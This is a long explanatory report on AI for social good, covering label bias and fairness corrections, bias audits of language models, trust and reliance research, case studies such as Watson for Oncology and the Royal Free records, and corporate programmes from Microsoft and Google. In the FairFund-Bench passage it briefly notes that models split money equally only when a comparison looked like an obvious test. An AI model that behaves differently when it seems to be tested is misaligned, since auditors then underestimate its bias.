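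When a team has to train a model on a poor label, such as arrests as a measure of crime, it can sometimes improve the model by giving it less information. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But a model that uses neighbourhood as an input will give that person a higher risk score, because more police also means more future arrests, so it will predict arrests better but crime worse. The researchers' rule is to leave out an input if, once the other inputs are known, it is associated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

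They tried this on an artificial version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted spending. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients, whatever the number of places. But a team usually can't observe the true outcome, so it has to assume whether an input is positively or negatively related to it. In a simulation based on 25,918 felony arrests, leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about crime and hurt under others.

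Correction during training changes what the computer tries to minimise, from error alone to

error + λ × gap,

where the gap might be the difference in recall between two groups, and λ sets how much accuracy the team is willing to give up to reduce it. A charity that buys a finished model can't do this. The method also doesn't suit every task. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, considered a well-known version and found it a poor fit for programmes that choose a fixed number of people.

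People can also correct bias after training by changing how they use a model's scores, without changing the model. Aiken and colleagues tried two such corrections on the poverty maps. The first shifted the predictions so that the averages for urban and rural regions matched those in the surveys. This sent more aid to rural areas in every country, which generally helped where they had been getting too little. But it could make the error worse in the Philippines and the United States, and it introduced a new error in Mexico. The second used separate cutoffs so that urban and rural regions each got the right number of places, and it came close to the correct split in all ten countries. Even with a correct split, the poorest villages may not get the aid, because the ranking of villages within rural areas stays the same.

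### What does correction cost?

Many researchers have assumed that a fairer model must be a less accurate one. Rodolfa and colleagues tested this in four settings:

- mental-health outreach to people who had been in jail in Johnson County, Kansas;
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California;
- support for pupils at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador;
- help for teachers whose appeals on the fundraising site DonorsChoose might fail.

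The first three were projects with public agencies, and the fourth was an imagined programme based on public data. Each could select only a limited number of people, buildings or appeals, so the researchers measured accuracy by precision among those selected and fairness by the ratio of recall between groups. Before correction, recall differed widely between groups in every setting. In Kansas, it was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador, where the ministry was concerned about pupils who were old for their year, the disparity was as much as 250%.

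The researchers then used one period of data to choose a separate cutoff for each group that would equalise recall, and tested those cutoffs on a later period. The gaps shrank substantially, while precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any setting.

In an invented example, a programme has 100 places, and 100 people in group X and 75 in group Y need help. With a single cutoff for both groups, X gets 70 places, which reach 51 of its people in need (51%), and Y gets 30, which reach 20 (27%). If 18 places are moved from X to Y, the programme reaches 11 fewer people in need in X and 10 more in Y. It then reaches 40 people in X and 30 in Y, which is 40% of those in need in each group. The total falls only from 71 to 70, because the people just above the cutoff in X were about as likely to need help as those just below it in Y.

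Rodolfa and colleagues present their results as counterexamples to a common assumption, not as a law, and they suggest two conditions under which correcting for bias could reduce accuracy more. One is a programme with so many places, and so low a cutoff, that a group must be given many extra places to reach a few more people in need. The other is a group whose records predict need poorly, like the newcomers in the earlier example of a city with 100 places. Group size also matters. In Kansas, the correction was less reliable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population studied, than for Black people.

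Caution is also needed because the four studies come from one research group and adjust for one characteristic at a time. They use past records, so they don't show who would have benefited in practice. The Kansas model predicted jail bookings, which are only a proxy for a person's need for mental-health care. Equal recall among people booked into jail might not mean equal recall among people who are ill.

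Still, other evidence suggests that correcting for bias often reduces accuracy only a little, if at all. Aiken and colleagues found that shifting the urban and rural averages slightly improved the overall accuracy of the maps in some countries. In the hospital study, the model trained on chronic conditions was worse at predicting spending but better at finding illness, so whether it lost accuracy depends on the measure. When the label is biased, a loss of measured accuracy may mean that the model has stopped reproducing the bias. A team has good reason to try a correction and measure the loss before deciding that fairness would reduce accuracy too much.

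### When nobody has recorded the group

Most of these checks and corrections require the team to know who belongs to which group. When the team doesn't know, it can try to predict this. Aiken and colleagues tested this approach by replacing the official classification of each region as urban or rural with a prediction from the satellite images. The first correction then made no significant difference in most countries, and the second did not help at all. A likely reason is that the prediction came from the same images as the poverty map, so it added little new information. Something similar could happen to a charity that guesses people's ethnicity from the addresses it already uses to predict need.

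Asking a sample of people is slower but usually better. ARMMAN could invite a few thousand mothers to state their caste and religion, and store the answers separately from the system that chooses whom to phone. Their answers could show whether SAHELI was passing over women from some groups, though they would not be enough to set a cutoff for each group.

The groups that a fairness test should compare also differ by country. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) argued from 36 interviews that several assumptions behind Western fairness research don't hold in India. A test for bias by race and sex would miss bias by caste and religion. The data may also describe the wrong person, because families often share a phone. This could affect SAHELI, whose designers recorded who in the family owned the phone. If a husband takes it to work, his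 wife may look uninterested in messages she never had a chance to hear. Comparing error rates by caste would not reveal this mistake, because the label itself would be wrong.

### Language models and people in need

Care services in Britain and the United States have begun using large language models to summarise case notes. A summary can influence who gets help even if there is no score or cutoff. The usual way to check for bias is to change one detail, such as a person's sex or name, and see whether the output changes.

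*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used the records of 617 older people in London. Rickman made a male and a female version of each record, had four models summarise both at several lengths, and compared the 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the two versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and more often, and tended to play down women's needs. Councils allocate care according to need, so women could receive less of it, although the study did not examine actual care decisions. Rickman also had to discard one measuring tool, a program that rates how positive a text is, because it rated the male and female versions of the original notes differently.

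Bias of this kind seems to be common. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that about 94% of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. Researchers may be more likely to publish when they find bias, though, and Rickman's results suggest that bias varies greatly between models.

Swapping names or pronouns is a limited test of bias. Kusner and Loftus, in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), point out that few aspects of identity are as easy to change as a name, so these tests can underestimate discrimination. Rickman left out notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific parts of the body, because the swapped versions would not have described a comparable situation. The test therefore didn't show how a model treats those cases, which may be among the most serious.

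The same technique works for countries and companies. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, placed different names in otherwise controlled texts and collected 1.9 billion data points. The models favored Western and wealthier countries over the global South, and this preference persisted when the questions were in Chinese or Russian. Larger models were more biased. An aid agency that uses a language model to sort reports from several countries has reason to repeat the test on its own material.

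The format of a test can change which bias it finds. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 language models 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The names suggested that the applicants were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female. The models slightly favoured the minority applicants when they rated one request at a time on a five-point scale, but put Asian applicants slightly behind white ones when they ranked several requests together.

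The largest change came when Lukk asked the models to divide $10,000. When the requests differed only in the names, nearly every model split the money equally. When the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, equal splits almost disappeared in the tests of race. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102. The models may have recognised the first version as a test, or responded as they had been trained to on similar examples. Equal treatment may also have been the right response to identical requests. An auditor who used only the obvious version would have underestimated the gap, whichever explanation is correct.

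The reason people gave for needing money mattered much more than their names. On average, the models gave $469 more to people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as losing a job when sales fell, than to those who had made a poor choice. People in trouble because of something like drinking got a further $691 less, though they got $795 more if they said they were in recovery. Surveys find similar attitudes among the public, but Lukk did not ask people to judge these particular requests. An audit by race and sex alone would miss this pattern, and a charity that helps people with addictions might find it the most harmful bias.

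## What makes such a system worthy of trust, and do people trust it?

How much people trust a system can differ from how trustworthy it is. A model that passes a bias audit can still help nobody if its intended users ignore it, and users can also faithfully follow a bad model.

Researchers call rejecting correct advice *under-reliance* and accepting wrong advice *over-reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how studies measure both, and describes *appropriate reliance* as the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A nurse may distrust a risk score but follow it anyway because her manager expects her to.

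*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is the more serious error in healthcare, because a health worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. Caution is less safe when a charity is rationing help. If ARMMAN's health workers ignored a good list, some women would not get a call that would have helped them.

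Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for machines. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) discusses the difference between trusting someone and merely relying on something, and warns that the phrase "trustworthy AI" encourages people to think of software as human. This concern is smaller if trustworthiness also covers the hospital, charity or company that operates the system, since these can make and break promises.

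### Trying to break it

Floridi and colleagues call an application trustworthy if it will very probably do good, or at least avoid harm. To test this they rely on *falsifiability*, which means stating what the system must do in a form that a test could show to be false. Floridi and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Name the critical requirements, without which the system could not or should not work. Safety is the obvious one.
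2. Try to break them in a protected setting, where a failure hurts nobody.
3. If they survive, test in a wider range of settings, and add less critical requirements.
4. Be ready throughout to change the system or stop using it.

A charity might require the tool that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays to find at least 90% of active cases. The team first runs it on stored X-rays from patients whose diagnosis is known. Next, one clinic uses it while a radiologist continues to read every image. Clinics with older machines and different patients then try it, and the charity withdraws it wherever it misses more than 10% of cases.

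These steps can show that a system is untrustworthy but never prove that it is trustworthy, because nobody can test it in every situation. Suppose a program that recommends drug doses gives no dangerous advice in 300 test cases. If its true rate of dangerous advice were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. Among 100,000 patients, that rate would mean 1,000 dangerous recommendations. This calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the test cases and that the program stays the same. Microsoft's chatbot Tay changed after its release because it kept learning from Twitter users, and it picked up their offensive language.

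The limit is less damaging if trustworthiness is a matter of probability, because every serious test that a system passes is then some evidence that it is trustworthy. A bigger weakness is that somebody has to choose the requirements and may choose the wrong ones. For example, the hospital algorithm that favoured white patients would have passed a test of how well it predicted spending.

Official lists can help with that choice. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's expert group on AI, set out seven requirements that largely match the seven characteristics in NIST's 2023 framework. The last column of the table gives an invented test for each one, applied to the tuberculosis tool.

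| EU guidelines | Closest item in the NIST framework | A test the tool could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No separate item | Staff catch 8 out of 10 errors planted in its results |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | It finds 90% of active cases at every clinic |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Nobody outside the clinic can open a named patient's scan |
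| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Nurses can explain correctly what a flag means |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | The share of cases missed differs by less than 2 points between women and men |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item | Deaths from tuberculosis fall in the district |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Every complaint gets an answer from a named person within a week |

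The EU guidelines come with a long list of questions for developers. NIST asks organisations to measure risks, decide how much risk they will tolerate, and be able to switch a system off, which is close to the fourth step above. Both lists cover more than a safety test does, but they are easier to satisfy on paper, because a team can answer a question about fairness by describing its good intentions, while a test produces a result.

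### IBM's cancer adviser

Some doctors rejected IBM's cancer software, Watson for Oncology, and the movement usually cites it as a system that lost doctors' trust, but other doctors trusted it more than they should have. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, found that its recommendations were based entirely on training by doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. They reflected those doctors' preferences rather than data on which patients had lived longer. Yet a doctor in Florida said his hospital described the software to patients as "a worldwide consultation". Hospitals with few specialists relied on it most, and they were probably the least able to spot its mistakes.

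IBM had no independent trial to show customers. Most of the published research measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors. Agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers and countries. In an unpublished Danish study it was about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the software. These rates show how closely Watson reproduced existing practice, but not whether Watson or the doctors were right when they disagreed.

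A year later, STAT obtained parts of two internal IBM presentations from the summer of 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported that doctors had trained the system on invented patients, including 635 lung cancer cases but only 106 ovarian cancer cases. For a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, Watson had recommended a drug that carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this advice came from system testing and was never given to a real patient, and the documents mentioned no harm to patients. IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was not "an accurate or timely representation" and that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genetics products.

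If the hospital is right about the bleeding patient, the test worked as intended. But IBM was already selling the software around the world before it had finished testing it in a safe setting. According to one of the presentations, the agreement studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", and a rigorous study could be embarrassing. Designing studies this way goes directly against falsifiability. The Danish hospital came closer to the recommended method because it compared the software's advice with its own doctors' decisions before committing itself, and was prepared to stop.

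### The Royal Free's patient records

People can also have good reason to distrust a system's operators even when the system works well. In September 2015 the Royal Free, a group of public hospitals in London, agreed to let Google's AI company DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records to test Streams, an app that alerts staff to acute kidney injury. Inside Privacy reports that the records contained identifying information.

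In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists several shortcomings, including that the hospital had not adequately told patients about the test. People can't object to a use of their data that they don't know about. The Commissioner also considered the number of records excessive, according to Digital Health, and thought that someone arriving at an emergency department would not expect an outside company to use their records to test a mobile app.

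Floridi and colleagues distinguish several levels of consent. A patient who reports an illness to a doctor gives *assumed* consent to some use of the information. *Explicit* consent can cover medical uses in general, while *informed* consent covers one particular use that researchers have explained. With *dynamic* consent, people can adjust their permissions over time. Assumed consent is plausible for a patient's own treatment, but much less so for testing a product on the records of every patient from the past five years.

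The ruling was against the hospital. DeepMind (2017) emphasised that it had acted on the Royal Free's instructions and that nobody had raised concerns about the security of the data. The law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) notes that the regulator imposed no fine. The regulator did require an audit and a proper legal basis for any future trial. By July 2019 it was satisfied with how the hospital was handling data in Streams, according to the ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), but it still had questions about how the hospital could have met its duty of confidence during the testing.

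In this case, two of Floridi and colleagues' recommendations conflict. Testing an app thoroughly before doctors rely on it requires many patient records, but respecting consent limits how many the team can use. The 2019 update mentions patient safety as a reason for processing large volumes of data during clinical testing. Safety may justify using that much data, but it doesn't explain why the hospital couldn't tell its patients.

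Fiona Caldicott, then the government's National Data Guardian, had raised the issue of trust in a letter to the hospital seven months before the ruling. She wrote that such apps would not deliver their full benefits unless patient data was handled openly and securely (Caldicott, 2016). That is a reasonable prediction, but the case can't confirm it, because patients who had never heard of the project could neither trust nor distrust it.

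### Whom to invite to an HIV session

HEALER looked sound, but its users found it hard to believe. Researchers at the University of Southern California built it for a homeless shelter that holds day-long sessions on HIV prevention. The shelter can manage only three or four young people at a time, so it hopes they will tell their friends. HEALER chooses the participants, as Yadav, Chan and colleagues describe in *Using Social Networks to Aid Homeless Shelters* (2016). It maps friendships from the Facebook contacts of young people who have signed up, estimates which friendships the map is missing, and simulates how information would spread. After each session the staff ask participants about their friends, and HEALER updates its plan.

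The shelter's staff would have picked the most popular young people. This often works badly, because popular people tend to share friends. Suppose two popular people have 10 friends each and share 8 of them, so together they can reach 12. If a quieter person with 5 friends in a different circle replaces one of them, the pair can reach 15. In simulations on two networks of 150 to 170 homeless young people, HEALER spread information to about 70% more people outside the sessions than an earlier program did. The simulations depend on assumptions about how often friends pass on what they learn, so they couldn't show whether HEALER would do as well at the shelter.

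Floridi and colleagues attribute the staff's confusion to a diagram of the friendships, but the researchers themselves, Yadav, Chan and colleagues, report in *POMDPs for Assisting Homeless Shelters* that the choices surprised the staff. The two accounts are compatible, because a diagram of friendships draws attention to the best-connected people and makes leaving them out look like a mistake.

The researchers then distinguished between explaining a choice and justifying it. Explaining it would mean describing the real calculation, which involved expected values over many possible futures. They preferred to justify it in terms the staff already found believable, such as how central or popular a young person was. But HEALER didn't choose people for their popularity, so this kind of justification could increase trust without giving the staff any way to notice when HEALER was wrong.

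An explanation can suit its audience without replacing the real reason with a different one. A page of expected values would have been useless to a shelter worker, but the staff could have understood a sentence such as "She has fewer friends, but you haven't reached any of them yet," which would have been much closer to the truth.

### Does explanation produce trust?

Floridi and colleagues state that explainability "breeds trust in, and fosters adoption of" socially good AI. The HEALER team tested a similar claim on about 200 online workers, with 50 playing each version of a game (Yadav, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2017, *Explanations Systems for Influential Maximizations Algorithms*). Each worker picked two people in an artificial network of 20, read why HEALER's choice was better, and tried again.

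Among workers given a short explanation with one reason, 36% made a new choice that fitted it, compared with 24% of those given no explanation. Among workers given a long explanation with several reasons, only 4.6% did, compared with 24.6% of those given none. The test may have been harder to pass with a long explanation, because a choice had to meet several conditions at once to fit it. But workers also rated the long explanations harder to understand, giving them 4.8 out of 10 compared with 6.0 for the short ones.

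The experiment measured persuasion more than good judgement. The researchers defined the user as someone who "wrongly thinks" that his or her own choice is the best one, so the explanations could give workers reasons to accept HEALER's advice but not to reject it.

More recent experiments do include wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. But people were no better at catching errors with an explanation. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with one and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20).

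The overall score can improve even when users get no better at catching errors. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A user who accepts 85% of its good advice and overrules 40% of its bad advice makes 68 + 8 = 76 correct decisions. If explanations make the user more compliant, so that they accept 90% of the good advice and overrule 38% of the bad, the total rises to about 80. The programme that employs the user would see only this improvement, although the user has become slightly worse at spotting mistakes.

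*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested AI-supported fact-checking with roughly 200 participants, a number inferred from its reported statistics. Those who trusted the AI more followed its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43), but differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. They also tended to use the AI's explanations, while participants with less trust tended to check the underlying evidence. "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one participant said. Since these are correlations, trust may lead people to accept explanations at least as much as the reverse.

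Explanations can also fail to win trust that a system deserves. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues in which people kept rejecting correct predictions even though the model explained them. It cites a 2023 study in which people who searched with ChatGPT reported more trust than people who used Google, although ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent.

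Explanations sometimes increase people's trust in a system, but the effects are small and the system doesn't reliably deserve the extra trust. A charity would probably do better to give staff easy access to the evidence behind a recommendation, and to test whether they catch planted errors, than to write more convincing explanations.

### What the public thinks

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. AI has changed a great deal since then, so the survey's figures may be out of date.

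Overall, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, including 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. The figure was 79% in Nigeria, 76% in India and 68% in China, but 42% in Britain, 41% in the United States, 32% in Germany, 28% in Japan and 25% in Finland. In the 17 countries with earlier data, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024, while the share of people worried about it rose from 49% to 62%.

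In the same survey, 58% of people thought AI systems were trustworthy, 12 points more than were willing to trust them. People had more faith in AI's technical ability (65%) than in its safety and ethics (52%). That fits the Royal Free case, where the complaint was about how a hospital treated its patients, not about whether the app worked.

Of the uses of AI in the survey, healthcare is the closest to the movement's own work. It was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries, with 52% willing to trust it, compared with 42% for AI in human resources. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people have confidence in doctors. If so, trust in a clinic's staff may make it easier to introduce both good and bad AI systems there.

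Wariness doesn't stop people from over-relying on AI. About two-thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes because of AI. General attitudes may not predict behaviour well. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on an AI's advice.

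National averages are an especially poor guide to how much the people served by social-good projects trust AI. Trust was higher among people who were younger, richer, university-educated or trained in AI. India's 76% therefore shows little about how a mother with no schooling would feel if she learned that a model had decided whether a health worker should phone her.

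## How do companies present their social-good programmes?

People judge a system partly by who runs it, and many social-good projects depend on a large technology company for money, staff or computers. Microsoft, Google, IBM and the foundation that controls OpenAI have published accounts of what they offer. Some programmes give charities cash or an engineer's time, while others mainly give *cloud credit*, which charities can spend only on renting the company's computers.

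### AI for Earth

Microsoft launched AI for Earth in July 2017 with $2 million for the first year. The programme covered agriculture, water, biodiversity and climate change. Microsoft's *Announcing AI for Earth* (2017) argued that the newest tools cost too much and required too much expertise for many researchers and charities. Microsoft therefore offered computer time, training and a few demonstration projects, one of which tested whether "smart" mosquito traps could monitor the health of wild species.

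The first 20 grants went to researchers working in ten countries, according to Microsoft's *AI for Earth and Our Oceans* (2017). The grants provided $235,000 worth of time on Azure, the company's cloud service, or about $12,000 per grant.

In December 2017 Microsoft raised its commitment to AI for Earth to $50 million over five years. Its *AI for Earth can be a game-changer for our planet* (2017), published in the programme's first year, sets out a three-stage plan that includes commercial use. Microsoft would first give small grants so that many groups could try an idea. It would then put more money and its own specialists into the most promising projects, and help the groups turn them into commercial services. Finally, it would look for ways to build the results into platforms, including its own, that anyone could use.

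The same announcement suggests what Microsoft counted as success. JTC, which develops industrial property for the government of Singapore, was using Microsoft's cloud to find faults in its buildings, and had cut energy costs by about 15% in the first three. Microsoft noted that buildings use about 40% of the energy in the United States, and concluded that a 15% improvement in buildings everywhere would reduce the world's energy use by 6% (0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06). But Microsoft was applying an American share to the whole world and treating three buildings in Singapore as a guide to all the others. Its Australian example was better because it measured something growers care about. Software from a company named The Yield had reduced rain-related closures of oyster harvests by 30%, which gave growers back four weeks a year.

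Later reports mostly gave grant totals. Microsoft's *Using AI to help our planet* (2018) reports more than 180 grants by December 2018, when the company and the National Geographic Society chose 11 winners from over 200 applicants in a joint contest. A later Microsoft sustainability report puts the total at more than 850 grants to organisations working in 110 countries. These totals measure how widely the company spread its help, but not whether the grants improved the environment.

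### The Planetary Computer

By 2020, Microsoft had concluded that computer time was not enough for its grantees, who still lacked environmental data, easy tools for analysing it, and a way to build on one another's work. Microsoft's *A healthy society requires a healthy planet* (2020) announced a "Planetary Computer" to supply all three, as the next phase of AI for Earth. People would be able to use this platform to search the state of the natural world by location. For instance, a forest manager who had been paying for surveys on foot would find satellite images, machine-learning tools and other users' maps of forest boundaries in one place.

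Microsoft intended the platform for "partners and customers" as well as grantees. It also granted $1 million to an international biodiversity-monitoring network within the Group on Earth Observations (GEO), an intergovernmental body. Later grants for work on the platform included cash. GEO offered year-long projects up to $60,000 in cash and another $60,000 in Azure credit.

Bruno Sánchez-Andrade Nuño, the first head of Microsoft's Planetary Computer, left after a little over two years. In his farewell post, *Today is my last day leading Microsoft's Planetary Computer*, he described a strategy based on open data and open-source software. He also called the platform "a profitable business opportunity", because openness makes it easier to adopt and creates "a natural anchor for commercial services". He saw no tension between openness and profit, since free data would bring in users, some of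 whom would pay for other things.

Microsoft has since retired the free service's "Hub", where researchers could analyse the data on Microsoft's computers as well as look it up. The Hub closed on 6 June 2024, and people with active projects had to find another arrangement, as Esri reported. (Esri sells mapping software and was recommending its own product as the replacement.) The catalogue of data has kept growing, from 24 petabytes (24 million gigabytes) when the Hub closed to over 80 now. Anyone can still use it for free, but a small charity has to find its own computers to analyse the data.

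Alongside the free catalogue, Microsoft now sells Planetary Computer Pro, a pay-per-use service that lets organisations manage their private maps and images. Its suggested uses include disaster response, conservation and precision farming, as well as power grids and "intelligence and surveillance". Microsoft is still developing the product, and in November 2026 it invited customers to try a feature for running AI models on their data.

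### Five programmes and a laboratory

AI for Earth was the first of five programmes that Microsoft grouped under the name AI for Good:

| Programme | Pledge | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Earth (2017) | $50 million | Agriculture, water, biodiversity, climate |
| AI for Accessibility (2018) | $25 million | Tools for people with disabilities |
| AI for Humanitarian Action (2018) | $40 million | Disasters, children, refugees, human rights |
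| AI for Cultural Heritage (2019) | About $10 million | Languages and other heritage under threat |
| AI for Health (2020) | $40 million | Medical research, global health, unequal access to care |

The $10 million figure for cultural heritage is the difference between the $165 million total Microsoft gave for all five programmes when it launched the health programme and the $155 million pledged to the other four. Most of the pledges ran for five years. Lerman (2018), in *Microsoft to invest $40 million in AI technology for humanitarian issues*, reported that the humanitarian money would consist of grants and technology licences. The health programme offered Microsoft data scientists' time, cloud computing and "select cash grants".

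Microsoft now does such work mainly through its AI for Good Lab, which has six branches where its data scientists work with local researchers. The company presents the lab's work by project. Current projects include spotting wildfires with cameras in California, assessing damage after disasters, predicting malnutrition in Kenya, and SPARROW, a solar-powered device that records wildlife in remote places. The lab still covers many of the old programmes' subjects but no longer organises its work under their names.

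The lab also holds competitions for outside groups. Microsoft's *Investing in Washington state changemakers* (2025) describes an investment of $5 million over two years in 20 organisations in the company's home state. Under the terms in Microsoft's *AI for Good Open Call*, the whole sum is Azure credit, an average of $250,000 each. Winners can also work with the lab's scientists. The credit could be very useful to a group with a large collection of satellite images, but it can't be spent on wages.

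A newer competition, LINGUA Africa, offers more cash. It supports AI in African languages that current systems handle badly, and its funders include the Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, which had a deadline of 15 June 2026, suggests up to $50,000 in cash for building a dataset and up to $250,000 for putting a tool to practical use, plus up to $400,000 in computing credit. The credit comes from both Microsoft and Google, perhaps because the competition has several funders. Winners must publish what they make under an open licence. The funders give priority to proposals that involve the community and explain who will benefit.

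### How the laboratory works with a partner

Few companies have described the daily work behind such programmes in detail. Kshirsagar and colleagues at Microsoft's lab are an exception. Before any modelling, the lab and the partner organisation discuss how people will use the output, what computers and technical staff the partner has, how the partner collected the data, and whether the data could identify people.

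Talks between the lab and its partners often narrow a project's scope. Partners tend to expect too much of AI because of the publicity around it. One wanted a model to detect an author's subtle intentions from a sentence or two, but had only a small collection of unlabelled documents. The lab persuaded it to sort the texts by topic instead and helped it label them. The partner could then add written sources to its research on how people affect natural resources.

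In another case, the Carter Center, an American peace organisation, was compiling a weekly report on the war in Syria for UN committees, foreign ministries and charities. Its analysts had to sort a growing number of incidents into categories such as shelling and aerial bombardment. The lab built a language model to do the sorting, which would otherwise take analysts thousands of hours, so they could spend more time studying the conflict. The benefit was an easier job for people whose work the lab considered worthwhile, and nothing in the account suggests that the war changed as a result.

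Kshirsagar and colleagues see two ways for AI to help a partner, by finding patterns in large datasets and by saving experts time. They write of the larger goal, "we do not concern ourselves with defining what is a positive impact". The partner decides what the project should achieve and how far it has succeeded. They advise the partner to track both the time saved and the effect on its mission, and they admit that the technical team often never sees what happens in the field.

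This division of labour is reasonable because statisticians in an office near Seattle know less about malnutrition or anti-poaching patrols than people who have worked on them for decades. It works less well when the partner's idea of success is flawed, as it might be with a police force that wants a model to direct patrols, because nobody on the project is responsible for objecting.

The lab also acknowledges that most projects are short. Companies usually keep improving a commercial model with new data from its users, but a one-off project rarely has the means to do that. Sometimes the lab runs the model once and hands over the results, which takes the least engineering but may have no lasting effect. A model that must run continuously needs somebody to pay for it and maintain it. Kshirsagar and colleagues observe that there are "many more press releases, blog posts, and promising published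 results" than working systems that do good.

The lab's director, Juan Lavista Ferres, described a more ambitious standard in 2025. In Microsoft's *FYAI*, a series of interviews with company leaders, he said that the lab assesses "whether and to what extent people's lives have been improved". His examples mostly concern earlier steps. One is a model that detects past floods from radar images, through cloud and at night. In Ethiopia it identified nearly three times as much flood-prone land as existing datasets. That is valuable if the extra land really floods, but the figure needs checking on the ground because too many false alarms would also enlarge the map. Another example, a tool that uses smartphone video to look for a blinding eye disease in premature babies, was still in development.

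The same pattern appears on the lab's research page, Microsoft's *AI For Good Lab* (2020), which the company updated in March 2026. It describes a system that finds abandoned fishing nets in sonar images with 94% accuracy and cuts manual review from hours to minutes. Divers still have to pull the nets out, so the number of nets removed would be a better measure of success. The number of animals saved would be better still, though much harder to count.

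### Google's contest and its flood warnings

Google announced its AI for Social Good programme on 29 October 2018. It brought together existing projects, including work on floods, whales and famine, according to the launch post quoted in *Google Launches “AI for Social Good” Program* (Wright, 2018). In one part of the programme, Google's researchers and engineers would work on problems with outside partners. In the other, Google.org would fund other people's projects through a contest called the AI Impact Challenge.

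The contest was open to charities, social enterprises and research institutions, and to ordinary companies if their project had a charitable purpose. *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, Google's review of the applications, reports 2,602 proposals from 119 countries. Twenty (under 1%) won and shared $25 million in grants. The average grant was $1.25 million, about a hundred times the average of AI for Earth's first grants. The winners also received coaching, cloud credit, consulting and a place in a six-month training scheme.

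The 20 winners of Google's call proposed a wide range of projects. Makerere University in Uganda planned to forecast air pollution in Kampala using cheap sensors. The Trevor Project, an American charity, wanted to estimate the suicide risk of young LGBTQ people who contacted it. Hand Talk, in Brazil, was translating Portuguese into sign language using an animated figure. Nine of the winners (45%) were American, compared with 33% of the applicants, though with so few winners that difference could be chance. Google acknowledges that it ran the call in English and that local networks of charities spread the word, so the applicants were probably not typical of the field.

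Google is more sceptical of AI in its review than most companies are in their publicity. The first of the review's seven lessons is that machine learning isn't always the right answer. Several applicants wanted to use deep learning, a powerful but opaque technique, to match people from a neglected group with legal information. A simple set of rules would have done nearly as well, faster and for less money, and the applicants could have explained it to their users. Lavista Ferres, by contrast, said that AI is "the only solution" for many of the problems his lab works on. Both could be right about their own projects, since nobody can check every satellite picture of the Amazon by hand. But a company that chooses projects for an AI laboratory will mostly see problems that suit AI, while an open contest such as Google's also attracts problems that don't.

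The proposals also support the suspicion that the availability of data influences which problems the movement works on. Health accounted for 27% of proposals, while applicants working on crisis response, economic opportunity and equality were more likely to lack usable data. Over half the charities that applied had never used AI before.

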